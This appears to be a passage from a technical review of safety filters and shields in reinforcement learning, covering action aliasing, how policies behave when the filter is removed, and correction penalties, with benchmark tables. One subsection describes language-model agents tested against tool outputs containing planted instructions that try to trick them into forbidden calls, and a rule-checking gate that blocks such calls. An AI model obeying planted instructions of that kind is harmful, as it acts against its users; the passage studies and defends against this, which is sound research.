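π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

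where π(a) is the probability of proposing action a, r(a) is the recorded reward and r̄ is the average recorded reward. For the third action, with a penalty of 1 where one applies, this gives:

| What the algorithm records | Average change in the blocked action's score | What the policy learns about the blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +0.02 | It is as good as its replacement |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.06 | It is worse than its replacement |
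| Executed action | 0 | Nothing |
| Both | −0.06 | It is worse than its replacement |

Recording the proposed action makes the policy *more* likely to propose the unsafe action, because the agent receives the best available reward whenever it does so. This effect, the simplest form of action aliasing, depends on which action the shield substitutes. If the shield picks one of the two safe actions at random, the unsafe proposal earns 0.5 on average, below the overall average of 0.71, and its score falls by 0.02.

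When the algorithm records the executed action, individual updates change the blocked action's score. The score rises when the executed action did worse than expected and falls when it did better. These changes cancel on average, so the blocked action ends up as untrained as it would be under a mask.

The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that the recorded actions come from the current policy. In the example, the policy proposes the first action 67% of the time, but the agent executes it 76% of the time. Random replacement in a continuous action space makes the mismatch far worse, because the agent may execute an action that the policy would almost never propose.

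Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so training on executed actions suits them better, although the critic then has to extrapolate to the blocked ones. Recording both avoids this extrapolation, because the penalty lowers the critic's value estimate for the blocked action.

### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe set. They trained policies with TD3, SAC, deep Q-networks (DQN), and two versions of PPO, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. They then ran the trained policies for 30 episodes with the filter still on.

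No filtered policy violated a constraint in training or deployment. On the quadrotor, where the methods differed more clearly, random replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection. Adding a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Punishment had the opposite effect in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, so its benefit evidently depends on the task.

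The averages hide large differences between algorithms. The share of quadrotor deployment steps on which the filter had to intervene was:

| Algorithm and correction | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete, random replacement | 2% | 0% | 82% | 32% |
| PPO, discrete, projection | 46% | 2% | 74% | 16% |
| PPO, continuous, random replacement | 23% | 10% | 86% | 41% |
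| PPO, continuous, projection | 47% | 44% | 68% | 57% |
| TD3, random replacement | 12% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| TD3, projection | 26% | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| SAC, random replacement | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| SAC, projection | 52% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Recording executed actions was clearly a mistake with PPO. The policies kept proposing unsafe actions on most steps, as one would expect if the recorded data contained no evidence against those proposals. With TD3 and SAC, what was recorded made little difference, and the type of correction mattered much more. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

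The ranking of the three methods also varies by algorithm. With TD3, masking earned slightly more reward than random replacement (−0.16 against −0.19; closer to zero is better). With continuous PPO and no penalty, projection did better than random replacement (−0.31 against −0.39). A developer who uses only one of these algorithms should check the results for that algorithm before relying on the average.

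Projection also had practical drawbacks. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the filter needed a fallback. Several projected actions in a row often left the agent very little room to choose its next action.

### What later work has changed

In 2022 there was little explanation of why masking outperformed penalties on games with many invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues give one for agents that train without a mask. They consider a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. Because the states share weights, the score also falls at the staircase, where the agent has never been and where "descend" is the only way forward. They prove an upper bound on its probability at the agent's first arrival:

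π(descend) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K grows with every update that makes the action less likely. The proof assumes that the action is worse than the best valid one in every visited state, and that the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly. A bonus for random exploration keeps the action's probability from reaching zero but doesn't stop it from falling.

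This suggests a risk for post-posed shields with penalties, although Zabounidis and colleagues did not study them. A penalty makes the blocked action worse than its replacement, which is the kind of gap the proof assumes. A robot that loses reward whenever it tries to reverse near people may have almost stopped reversing by the time it first reaches a dead end. Masking avoids this risk because it doesn't lower the blocked action's score, but for the same reason, the policy continues to need the mask.

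Their remedy keeps the mask in training and gives the network a second task, predicting which actions are valid. "Valid" here covers both usefulness and safety, so walking into lava counts as invalid. Training penalises mistakes more heavily if they would change the policy's behaviour more. The correlation between valid and invalid states fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. At deployment, the policy scored 43.2 with the network's own predictions as the mask, against 43.9 with the true mask. The policy then no longer needs an outside source of masks, which many real settings lack, but it still relies on a learned filter. That filter has no formal guarantee, because a single wrong prediction can let an unsafe action through.

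Melcer and colleagues do train the blocked scores directly, but for numerical stability rather than safety. They limit how far apart the scores can drift and pull the score of every blocked action towards that of the lowest-scoring permitted action. In the three-action example with scores 2, 1 and 0, this would raise the unsafe action's score from 0 to 1 and its unmasked probability from 9% to 21%. With scores of 4, −1 and 0, it would lower the probability from 1.8% to 0.7%. In both cases, the unsafe action becomes as likely as the least likely safe one, so it will be unlikely only if the policy has learned to avoid that safe action.

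*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) improves how a post-posed shield chooses replacements for unsafe actions. Random selection and fixed backup controllers ignore how well a safe action serves the task. The paper's shield checks whether the policy will stay safe for the next several steps. If it won't, the shield simulates possible futures with its corrections included and picks an action that does well in them. In grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path, even when the environment differed from the one in training. The simulation updates only a temporary copy of the agent's action values, so the shield improves the system's performance without changing the underlying policy.

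The main advance on projection is Markgraf and colleagues' 2025 analysis of action aliasing, which offers an explanation for why projection without a penalty did worse than random replacement in the older benchmark.

### Which gap remains without the shield

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when a mask is removed and the policy can choose actions whose scores were never trained. Their agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game, with a mask that restricted which units they could select. With the mask, the average return was 40 on every map. Without it, the return was 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest, where the agents spent at least three quarters of the game trying to command units that weren't there. Invalid commands only waste a turn in this game, but it is a fairly safe inference that a masked policy would choose dangerous actions as readily, since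 the gradient for masked actions is zero whatever the reason for the mask.

If training with a post-posed shield recorded the policy's proposed actions, removing the shield leaves the policy acting on scores that training may have pushed the wrong way. The single-state experiments of Markgraf and colleagues and the navigation results of Yang and colleagues support this for projection. The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues gives only indirect evidence for random replacement, because they never switched the filter off.

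Some unfiltered behavior can still be inferred from their numbers. Discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty had an intervention rate of roughly zero, so most of its 30 episodes would probably have gone the same way with the filter off. Continuous PPO trained on executed actions needed correction on 86% of steps and almost certainly depends on its filter. With the filter removed, it might still be no worse than a policy that never had one, since continuous PPO without any filter had a violation rate of 94%.

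Alshiekh and colleagues and Krasowski and colleagues both implemented the two designs, but neither group trained the same agent behind each shield and then switched both shields off. The claim that a penalty in a post-posed design leaves a safer policy than a mask does is therefore an inference. A masked agent never proposes a blocked action, so there is no count of interventions to hint at how safely it would act without the mask. A developer can get a similar figure by computing, at each step of a masked run, how much probability the policy would have given to the blocked actions without the mask. In the three-action example, that figure is 9%.

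## What happens when the filter is switched off after training

According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), an operator may discard a shield once learning has produced an optimal policy. Several groups have tested whether this is safe by switching filters off. Their results range from no loss to a collision in almost every episode.

### Spacecraft docking with four kinds of filter

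The broadest test is the 2022 study by Hamilton and colleagues, who trained 880 agents on the pendulum and two spacecraft docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. It docks if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and crashes if it arrives faster. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

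The study used four filters, which differ in how they detect and correct unsafe actions. A filter detects an unsafe action either by using a formula for the safe set or by simulating what would happen if a backup controller took over. It then either switches to the backup controller or picks the nearest safe action.

There were five training set-ups. Two had no filter, and one of these penalised the agent for speeding. The other three had a filter: one changed nothing else, one added a penalty for each intervention, and one recorded the executed action in place of the proposed one. Hamilton and colleagues used each set-up with both PPO and SAC. For PPO in the plane, the share of runs that docked with the filter on and off was:

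| Training set-up | Formula, backup (on → off) | Formula, nearest action (on → off) | Simulation, backup (on → off) | Simulation, nearest action (on → off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% → 47% | 61% → 37% | 73% → 27% | 49% → 20% |
| No filter, speeding penalty | 67% → 68% | 68% → 69% | 91% → 93% | 78% → 76% |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% → 83% | 96% → 23% | 92% → 34% | 96% → 19% |
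| Filter, intervention penalty | 88% → 89% | 93% → 80% | 73% → 46% | 95% → 77% |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Performance dropped the most when the filter was switched off for agents that had trained with a filter but no intervention penalty. With three of the four filters, these agents docked in more than 90% of runs with the filter on and in 19% to 34% with it off. The intervention penalty reduced the drop but didn't always eliminate it.

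Hamilton and colleagues write that an agent can become dependent on a filter only by training with one. However, some agents trained without a filter also do much worse without one than with one. In the third column, such agents docked in 73% of runs with the filter on and 27% with it off, a drop of 46 points. Agents trained with the filter docked in 92% of runs with it on and 34% with it off, a drop of 58 points. Most of the 58-point drop therefore comes from losing the filter's help during the test. On their own, the filter-trained agents were about as good at docking as agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

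But with those same three filters switched off, the filter-trained agents exceeded the speed limit on 84% to 93% of steps, compared with 37% to 45% for the agents trained with neither filter nor penalty. Action aliasing would produce this difference.

In the first column, docking barely changed when the filter was switched off, but agents trained without a penalty were then speeding on about two thirds of steps, so they still depended on the filter. Agents trained with the intervention penalty were speeding on about one step in 565. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this filter, which combines a formula with a backup controller, as the one least likely to create dependence, but that recommendation holds only for agents trained with the penalty.

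In three dimensions, the losses were smaller. When the first three filters were switched off, the docking rates of unpenalised agents fell from 60% to 55%, 68% to 54% and 50% to 44%, while penalised agents had no measurable loss. Even without the filter, the unpenalised agents docked more often than agents trained with neither filter nor penalty, which docked in 23% to 28% of runs. The fourth filter intervened on every step. Agents that docked in 80% of runs without it docked in 3% with it on, and agents trained with it never docked when it was off.

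### PPO and SAC

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, but the docking results are weak evidence for this. SAC agents almost never docked in any set-up, so removing the filter could hardly lower their success rate. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the SAC agents' failures partly to the reward, which its designers had chosen with PPO in mind.

Switching off the filter reduced return more for SAC than for PPO. Among unpenalised agents in the plane trained with the filter that combines simulation and a backup controller, return fell from 0.5 to −49 for SAC and from 2 to −22 for PPO. SAC lost more partly because its unfiltered runs lasted about three times as long, which left more time to collect speeding penalties. Return also fell for SAC agents trained without a filter or a penalty, from 0.4 to −37.

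The pendulum gives a fairer comparison because both algorithms learned to balance it. In most set-ups, switching the filter off made practically no difference with either algorithm. The exception was PPO with executed actions recorded, which averaged a return of 851 out of a possible 1,000 with the filter on and 307 with it off. Without the filter, the pendulum left its permitted range after about 65 of the 200 steps. PPO agents that never had a filter scored 987, so in this case training with the filter left the policy much worse. SAC agents with executed actions recorded scored 985 with the filter on or off.

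The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues showed the same pattern. A developer's choice of what to record can therefore make a PPO policy depend on the filter, even on a task where ordinary training does not.

### The Snake experiments

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested a probabilistic shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield blocks the corridors where the risk of a collision within a limited number of moves exceeds a threshold. If the risk exceeds the threshold in every corridor, the shield leaves only the safest one open.

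The researchers trained four agents with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table in ordinary Q-learning. One agent had no shield, and one had a shield with a threshold of 1%. The other two had what the researchers call informed shields, with thresholds of 1% and 50%. An informed shield gives the agent a reward of −100 for each action it blocks, the same as for losing a game.

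After training, each frozen policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed so similarly that chance could explain the differences. They never crashed and lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best, although it had earned the least reward during training. It had lost 100 points for each game it lost by crashing, which gave it direct evidence about danger that the shield prevented the others from getting.

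Penalizing blocked actions closed less than half of the 172-game gap between the unshielded agent and the one with the plain shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The agent is penalized for a move that could lead to a crash later, so it may find it hard to connect the penalty with the crash.

If this were the main problem, the 1% informed shield should have taught the agent less than the 50% one, because it also penalises slightly risky moves, where a crash is usually several moves away or depends on what the other snake does. But the agent trained with the 1% threshold won more games without a shield, 776 against 741. That gap is just under two standard errors, so it would be weak evidence alone, but a second experiment also favoured the 1% threshold. In that experiment, the agent got more reward for apples and none for cutting off its opponent. The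 1% informed shield clearly reduced crashes in unshielded play, while agents with the 50% informed shield, like those with the plain shield, failed to learn the safety constraints.

A likelier reason for the difference between the two thresholds is how many risky moves they penalise. A 50% threshold leaves a move with a 40% chance of a crash both open and unpenalised. (The agent can still learn from the crashes that follow, but evidently that wasn't enough.)

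This doesn't explain why even the agent trained with the 1% informed shield won 94 fewer games than the unshielded agent. Tactics may explain part of the gap. All three shielded agents in the main experiment concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which requires getting close to it. That works well while a shield blocks fatal turns, but much less well once the shield is removed. However, the apple-eating agent had no incentive to cut off the other snake, and it also played worse without its shield than an agent trained without one.

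The remaining explanation is that the agent lacks experience. An informed shield penalises the first wrong move from a position that the shield permits, but the agent doesn't learn what to do after making that move. Varying how many moves the shield looks ahead while keeping the threshold fixed would test the paper's own explanation directly, but the paper does not include this experiment.

### Later results

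Newer studies have found large losses in other settings, such as Yang and colleagues' navigation task. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues reported that policies trained with action masks in complex computer games collapsed without the masks, unless a learned mask replaced them.

Gadipudi and colleagues (November 2026) report the most extreme result. With the filter off, their SAC policies brought every robot to its goal but collided in 98% of episodes. Adding the reward terms from CBF-RL lowered the collision rate to 44%, but those robots reached few of their goals. The experiment used three training seeds with 100 test episodes each. It did not include a policy trained without a filter, so it can't show whether ordinary training would have done better.

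Older results from Huang and Ontañón show that a policy can perform much worse once its filter is removed and still outperform one that never had a filter. On their largest map, agents trained with a mask that blocked invalid commands averaged a return of 17.4 after the mask was removed. Agents trained without a mask averaged at most 0.5, regardless of the penalty for invalid commands. A randomly chosen unit was valid only about 0.3% of the time, so the agents without a mask hardly ever reached a reward to learn from. On the smallest map, where valid commands were much easier to find, the best agent trained without a mask did better, reaching 40 compared with 33.5 for the agent whose mask was removed.

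The results differ from those in Snake mostly because of what ordinary training can achieve in each game. A Snake agent without a shield can learn the game and learn from its crashes at the same time, so a shield takes away useful evidence. In the large strategy game, training without a mask makes no progress, so only a policy trained with one can do the task.

### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have trained language-model agents with a filter that blocks actions in real time and then tested them with and without it, so the evidence on whether agents learn to rely on a filter comes from games, robotics and simulated control.

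The closest experiment is in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026). Language-model agents carry out office tasks by calling software tools, for example to send a payment or an email. A program called a gate checks each call against rules compiled from a written policy and can refuse the call. Some of the text the tools return contains instructions planted to trick the model into making forbidden calls.

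Yu had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempt the training tasks with the gate off, then used the gate to identify the forbidden calls. Training then taught the model to prefer its successful, rule-abiding attempts to those that ended in a forbidden call. On new tasks with the gate off, the share of attempts containing a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. With the gate on, the share in which it intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%. A control model trained on failures that contained no forbidden calls remained at 31.9%, so the reduction evidently came from learning from the gate's decisions.

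This shows that a filter's decisions can teach a policy to comply, but not what blocking does to learning, because the gate blocked nothing while the model generated its main training data. The training data for a smaller experiment, on an airline booking task, did include 102 successful conversations recorded with the gate on. Without the gate, the resulting model broke the rules on 46.8% of the calls that changed a booking. Yu did not train a matching model on conversations recorded with the gate off, so the effect of the blocking is unknown.

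In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) also use one set of rules both to block calls and to compute a training reward. They tested the blocker on seven models without training them, and used the reward to train another model without the blocker. One version of the blocker warns the model when it attempts a forbidden call. This would matter in a test of dependence on the filter, because a language model trained with these warnings could at least learn which of its calls had been refused, while a robot whose filter silently corrects its actions gets no such message.

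### What a sound test needs

The policy must stay frozen during the test. If it keeps learning, it can learn from the crashes that the test counts, and the score will then partly measure how fast it recovers. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield, and Hamilton and colleagues also froze the policy for each evaluation. The policy should also choose actions the same way it would in deployment, since random exploration causes failures that a deployed policy might avoid.

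The runs with and without the filter should start from the same states, ideally in pairs that share the simulator's random numbers, so the tester can find the proposed action that made the two runs diverge. The choice of starting states also affects the result. Hamilton and colleagues started the pendulum only in states where the filter had time to act. This makes the filtered runs fair, but it doesn't show how the policy alone would cope if pushed into a worse state.

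Several training runs are needed because testing a few policies on many games doesn't make up for having few policies. Könighofer and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so their 1,000 games measure each policy precisely but give little evidence of what another run with the same settings would produce.

The docking study shows how large this uncertainty can be. Four results in the table above come from agents trained with neither filter nor penalty and tested with the filter off. The type of filter played no part in these results, so they should be repeats of one experiment, but they are 47%, 37%, 27% and 20%. Each is an average over ten agents with 100 test runs apiece. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the standard deviation of these averages would be about 1.5 percentage points. If each agent either always docked or never did, it would be about 15 points. The actual figure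 is 12, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten than to 1,000.

A gap of 20 points between two rows of that table could therefore easily be due to chance. The changes from on to off are more reliable, because they compare the same agents. Results for each seed would show how many agents had become dependent on the filter, but the published standard deviations of the success rate can't show this because they pool all the runs. For a 34% success rate the study reports a standard deviation of 0.47, which is the value for any set of runs in which 34% succeed, whether or not the agents differ.

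A test also needs agents that trained without the filter, as the available results show:

| Experiment and score | Never had the filter, off | Never had the filter, on | Trained with the filter, on | Trained with the filter, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in the plane, simulation and backup, no penalty (PPO) | 27% | 73% | 92% | 34% |
| Snake, plain shield | 87% | 91% | 91% | 70% |
| Navigation, Yang and colleagues | 51% | not tested | 99% | 39% |
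| Strategy game, largest map (return) | 0.5 | not tested | 40 | 17.4 |

Filter dependence, the gap between the last two columns, is large in every row. But compared with a policy that never had the filter, the policy trained with one is 17 percentage points worse in Snake and 13 points worse in the navigation task when the filter is off. It is far better in the strategy game, and the difference in the docking task is too small to show which policy is better.

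Finally, the test has to count violations separately from reward and task success. Judged only by how many robots reached their goals, SAC would have seemed not to need its filter in the experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues. Similarly, in Pranger and Könighofer's grid world with lava, an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, in results averaged over five training runs.

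Adding a safety penalty to the score doesn't solve this. The docking agents that trained behind the formula-and-backup filter without a penalty were evaluated with a penalty of at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, yet they scored higher with the filter off (−18.3) than with it on (−22.5). A score as low as −22.5 is possible only if the agents were also speeding on many of the steps when the filter was supposed to prevent it, presumably by tiny amounts. Runs with the filter on lasted longer, so these small penalties had more time to add up. The tester therefore needs to know how often the system broke the limit, by how much and for how long, with the filter on as well as off.

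A violation count can also make a policy look safer than it is if the policy has stopped attempting the actions the filter checks. In Yu's airline task, one trained model committed no violations with the filter off because it never tried to change a booking in 60 simulated conversations. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks. Testers should therefore also record how often the policy attempts the actions the filter checks.

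Detecting rare violations takes many test runs. If a policy causes an accident in 3% of its runs, a test of 100 runs will include no accidents about one time in twenty.

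## Penalising the policy for each correction

A correction penalty deducts points from the reward whenever the filter has to change the proposed action, so that an unsafe proposal earns less than its safe replacement. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the new reward in this general form:

r′(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)) − w P(a, φ(s, a))

P measures the correction and is zero if the filter doesn't change the action. The weight w sets how much corrections matter compared with the task. Because P depends directly on the proposed action a, a safe action earns more reward than the unsafe proposals the filter would replace with it. Without the penalty, they would all earn the same reward.

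If the filter picks the nearest safe action, the best policy under any positive penalty weight never triggers a correction. Whenever the filter would replace a with φ(s, a), the policy can propose φ(s, a) itself and earn the same task reward without the penalty. From the same starting states, the best policy would therefore behave identically with the filter off. Training only approximates this policy, and how close it gets depends on the form of the penalty and on the weight.

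### Constant, squared and barrier-based penalties

The simplest penalty deducts the same amount from the reward for every intervention. Krasowski and colleagues used it in their benchmark, and so did the informed shields in Snake.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead use the squared size of the correction, ‖a − φ(s, a)‖², which gave the best results in their experiments. If the parts of an action have different units, such as a steering angle and a motor torque, the part with the larger numbers will dominate the penalty. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) avoid this in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* by dividing each part of the correction by half the width of its permitted range before squaring.

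A barrier-based penalty measures how badly the proposal fails the safety condition. In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues add this term to the reward, where v is the proposed velocity, v′ the executed one and n·v ≥ c the filter's safety condition:

r_cbf = min(n·v − c, 0) + exp(−‖v − v′‖² / σ²) − 1

The first part is minus the amount by which the proposal misses the condition. The rest is 0 for a safe proposal and falls towards −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by σ. When the barrier function is the distance to an obstacle, n has length 1, so the shortfall equals the length of the correction and the first part is an unsquared correction penalty.

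For the agent half a metre from a wall, where the filter caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second, the deductions before weighting are as follows (with σ = 0.5, the value Yang and colleagues use for navigation):

| Proposed speed | Constant | Squared | Barrier-based (CBF-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 m/s | 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2 m/s | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 m/s | 1 | 90.25 | 10.5 |

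Suppose the policy currently proposes about 10 metres per second, with a little random noise. It almost never samples a safe speed, so a constant penalty deducts 1 point almost every time and gives it no signal to slow down. The squared penalty falls from 90.25 to 72.25 if the policy slows from 10 to 9, and slowing down reduces it at any speed above the limit. Near the limit the squared penalty is weak, because exceeding the limit by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01. An unsquared penalty, such as the one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), falls at the same rate all the way to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with penalties proportional to the correction often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none.

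Some methods put the penalty in the policy's loss function instead of the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls this an anticipation loss, which pulls each proposal towards its filtered version. It should teach the policy something slightly different from a reward deduction, because a loss term penalises only the current proposal, while a deduction also lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the correction. A policy trained on the reduced reward can therefore learn to avoid states where corrections are likely.

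### How much weight the penalty needs

Even a small penalty can rescue a training run that action aliasing has completely stalled. Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC behind a filter on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a hinged pole. Without a penalty, 4 of 10 runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned. All four stalled runs recovered with a squared penalty weighted at 0.3, but with a weight of 1, one of them recovered only partially.

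The algorithm also has to assign the penalty to the proposed action. When Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic on executed actions instead, one run in ten stalled despite the penalty.

Random exploration is one reason why the weight matters. Suppose the agent near the wall earns its executed speed as a reward, minus w times the squared correction, and explores with noise of 0.2 metres per second (one standard deviation). Considering a single step, the most profitable speed to aim for is:

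| Weight | Speed the policy aims for | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| 1 | 0.61 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 10 | 0.39 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 100 | 0.18 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

With the two lower weights, the policy learns a target speed above the limit of 0.5. The filter reduces the fast proposals to the limit for a small penalty, and the agent loses less speed when noise makes a proposal slow. With the two higher weights, the policy learns a target speed well below the limit, so its noise rarely triggers a correction. A developer can reduce both errors by lowering the noise towards the end of training, because all four target speeds then approach 0.5.

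### A dose-response experiment with a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight by a factor of a thousand. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds, earning a reward of up to 1 at each of 250 steps for staying close to a moving reference point. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving the region.

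The researchers trained with PPO behind a predictive filter, with a squared penalty, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. For comparison, they trained other policies without the filter and with a constant penalty for each violation. Each setting had five training runs, and the researchers flew the finished policies from 100 starting states:

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
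|---|---|---|
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |

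Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 increases the return with the filter off from 31.2 to 210.7 and lowers the return with the filter on by only 3.4 points. A developer who tunes the weight with the filter on would choose 1, the best setting by that measure, and get a policy that can barely fly the path without the filter. If the filter is going to be removed, the weight needs to be tuned with the filter off.

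At a weight of 10, the averages were equal with the filter on and off, but the policy was less reliable without it. The standard deviation across flights was 14 with the filter on and 50 with it off, so some unfiltered flights must have gone badly. At a weight of 100, the unfiltered standard deviation was 19. The comparison didn't include a weight of zero, so we can't tell whether a weight of 0.1 reduced the policy's dependence on the filter at all.

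With the filter off, every policy still broke its limits, even the one trained with a penalty weight of 100, although higher weights led to fewer violations. The return measures only how closely the drone follows the figure-eight, parts of which lie outside the permitted region, so an unfiltered policy can recover all of its return without becoming safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter even after training with a penalty.

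The policies trained without a filter had the opposite problem, since adding one lowered their return. For the policy with no penalty, the return fell from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the filter keeps every policy inside the limits. But the best policy trained with the filter earned 214.1 with the same filter in place, so at least 13.9 of the 21.9 lost points came from how the no-penalty policy had been trained. The no-penalty policy also changed its motor commands about twice as sharply as the one trained with a weight of 1, a sign of chattering.

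The team also flew a real quadrotor, where the highest possible return was 375. Policies trained with the filter and weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 earned 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 when a violation penalty was added to it. These returns were measured with the filter on, and the paper gives none for real flights with it off.

If the filter will stay on, the theorem by Oh and colleagues gives less reason to add a penalty, and *FAITH* omits it so that safety does not compete with the task. The stalled cart-pole runs are still a practical reason to add a small one.

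### Violations after the filter is removed

Kushwaha and Biron measured violations directly. They trained SAC behind the filter with a correction penalty of 0.3, froze the policies and ran them with the filter off. They also trained SAC without a filter, both with and without a penalty for violations. The share of episodes that broke a limit the filter was meant to protect was:

| Task | Filter and correction penalty, filter off | No filter, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty |
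|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 29.5% | 32.4% | 6.0% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 15.3% | 58.0% | 1.2% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, tracking | 2.1% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, balancing | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, tracking | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

In every row, the policy trained with the filter and correction penalty was safer on its own than one trained with neither. Kushwaha and Biron describe the quadrotors' filter as a backstop by the end of training. But in cart-pole balancing, the policy had learned almost nothing about safety from the filter and penalty together.

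The results were worse still in two tasks that reward a simulated body for running fast but impose a speed limit. With the filter off, the policies broke the limit in 80% and 84% of episodes. The best legal speed in these tasks is the limit itself, and with the filter on, the policies were close to it on 69% and 99% of steps, compared with at most 3% for the quadrotors. That close to the limit, a small error is enough to cross it, and a squared penalty barely discourages small errors.

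The last column shows that penalising actual violations, with no filter during training, produced the safest unfiltered policies. However, in the plane tracking task, this approach caused 13.8 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 5.7 when the filter was on. It also produced lower returns on the quadrotors, for example 192 against 213 in 3D tracking. The extra violations in training may be acceptable to a developer who trains in a simulator and plans to deploy without a filter, but probably not to one who trains on real hardware.

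(The comparison is somewhat unfair to the correction penalty. Kushwaha and Biron chose its weight to prevent stalled runs on cart-pole and used the same weight everywhere. The drone results suggest that a weight chosen for unfiltered safety could be much higher.)

### CBF-RL: what the filter adds to the reward

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for removing the filter, and they tested its two components separately. In their navigation task, an agent had to cross a square world to a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. They trained with PPO in 4,096 parallel copies of the environment and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts:

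| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

In this test, the policy's ability to act safely without the filter came almost entirely from the safety reward. For a policy trained with the filter, adding the reward raised the success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. Training with the reward alone already gave 91.9%, so adding the filter gained only 8 layouts in 1,000, less than one standard error.

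The safety reward worked without the filter because the simulator can compute it from the proposed velocity and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It also gave the agent far more information about danger than the task reward did. The task reward subtracted 1 point for a collision and added 20 points per step for moving at full speed towards the goal. The safety term had a weight of 100, so an agent that missed the barrier condition by 0.2 units of speed lost about 35 points. With such a small collision penalty, ordinary training was a weak baseline. A larger penalty might have closed part of the gap, as it did for Kushwaha and Biron, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

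The filter made more difference in a harder version of the task, where random disturbances with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed pushed the agent. Running unfiltered, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward alone. That gap is about three standard errors, counting only the variation between layouts. Training runs also vary, as the docking study showed, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so another pair of runs might give a different gap.

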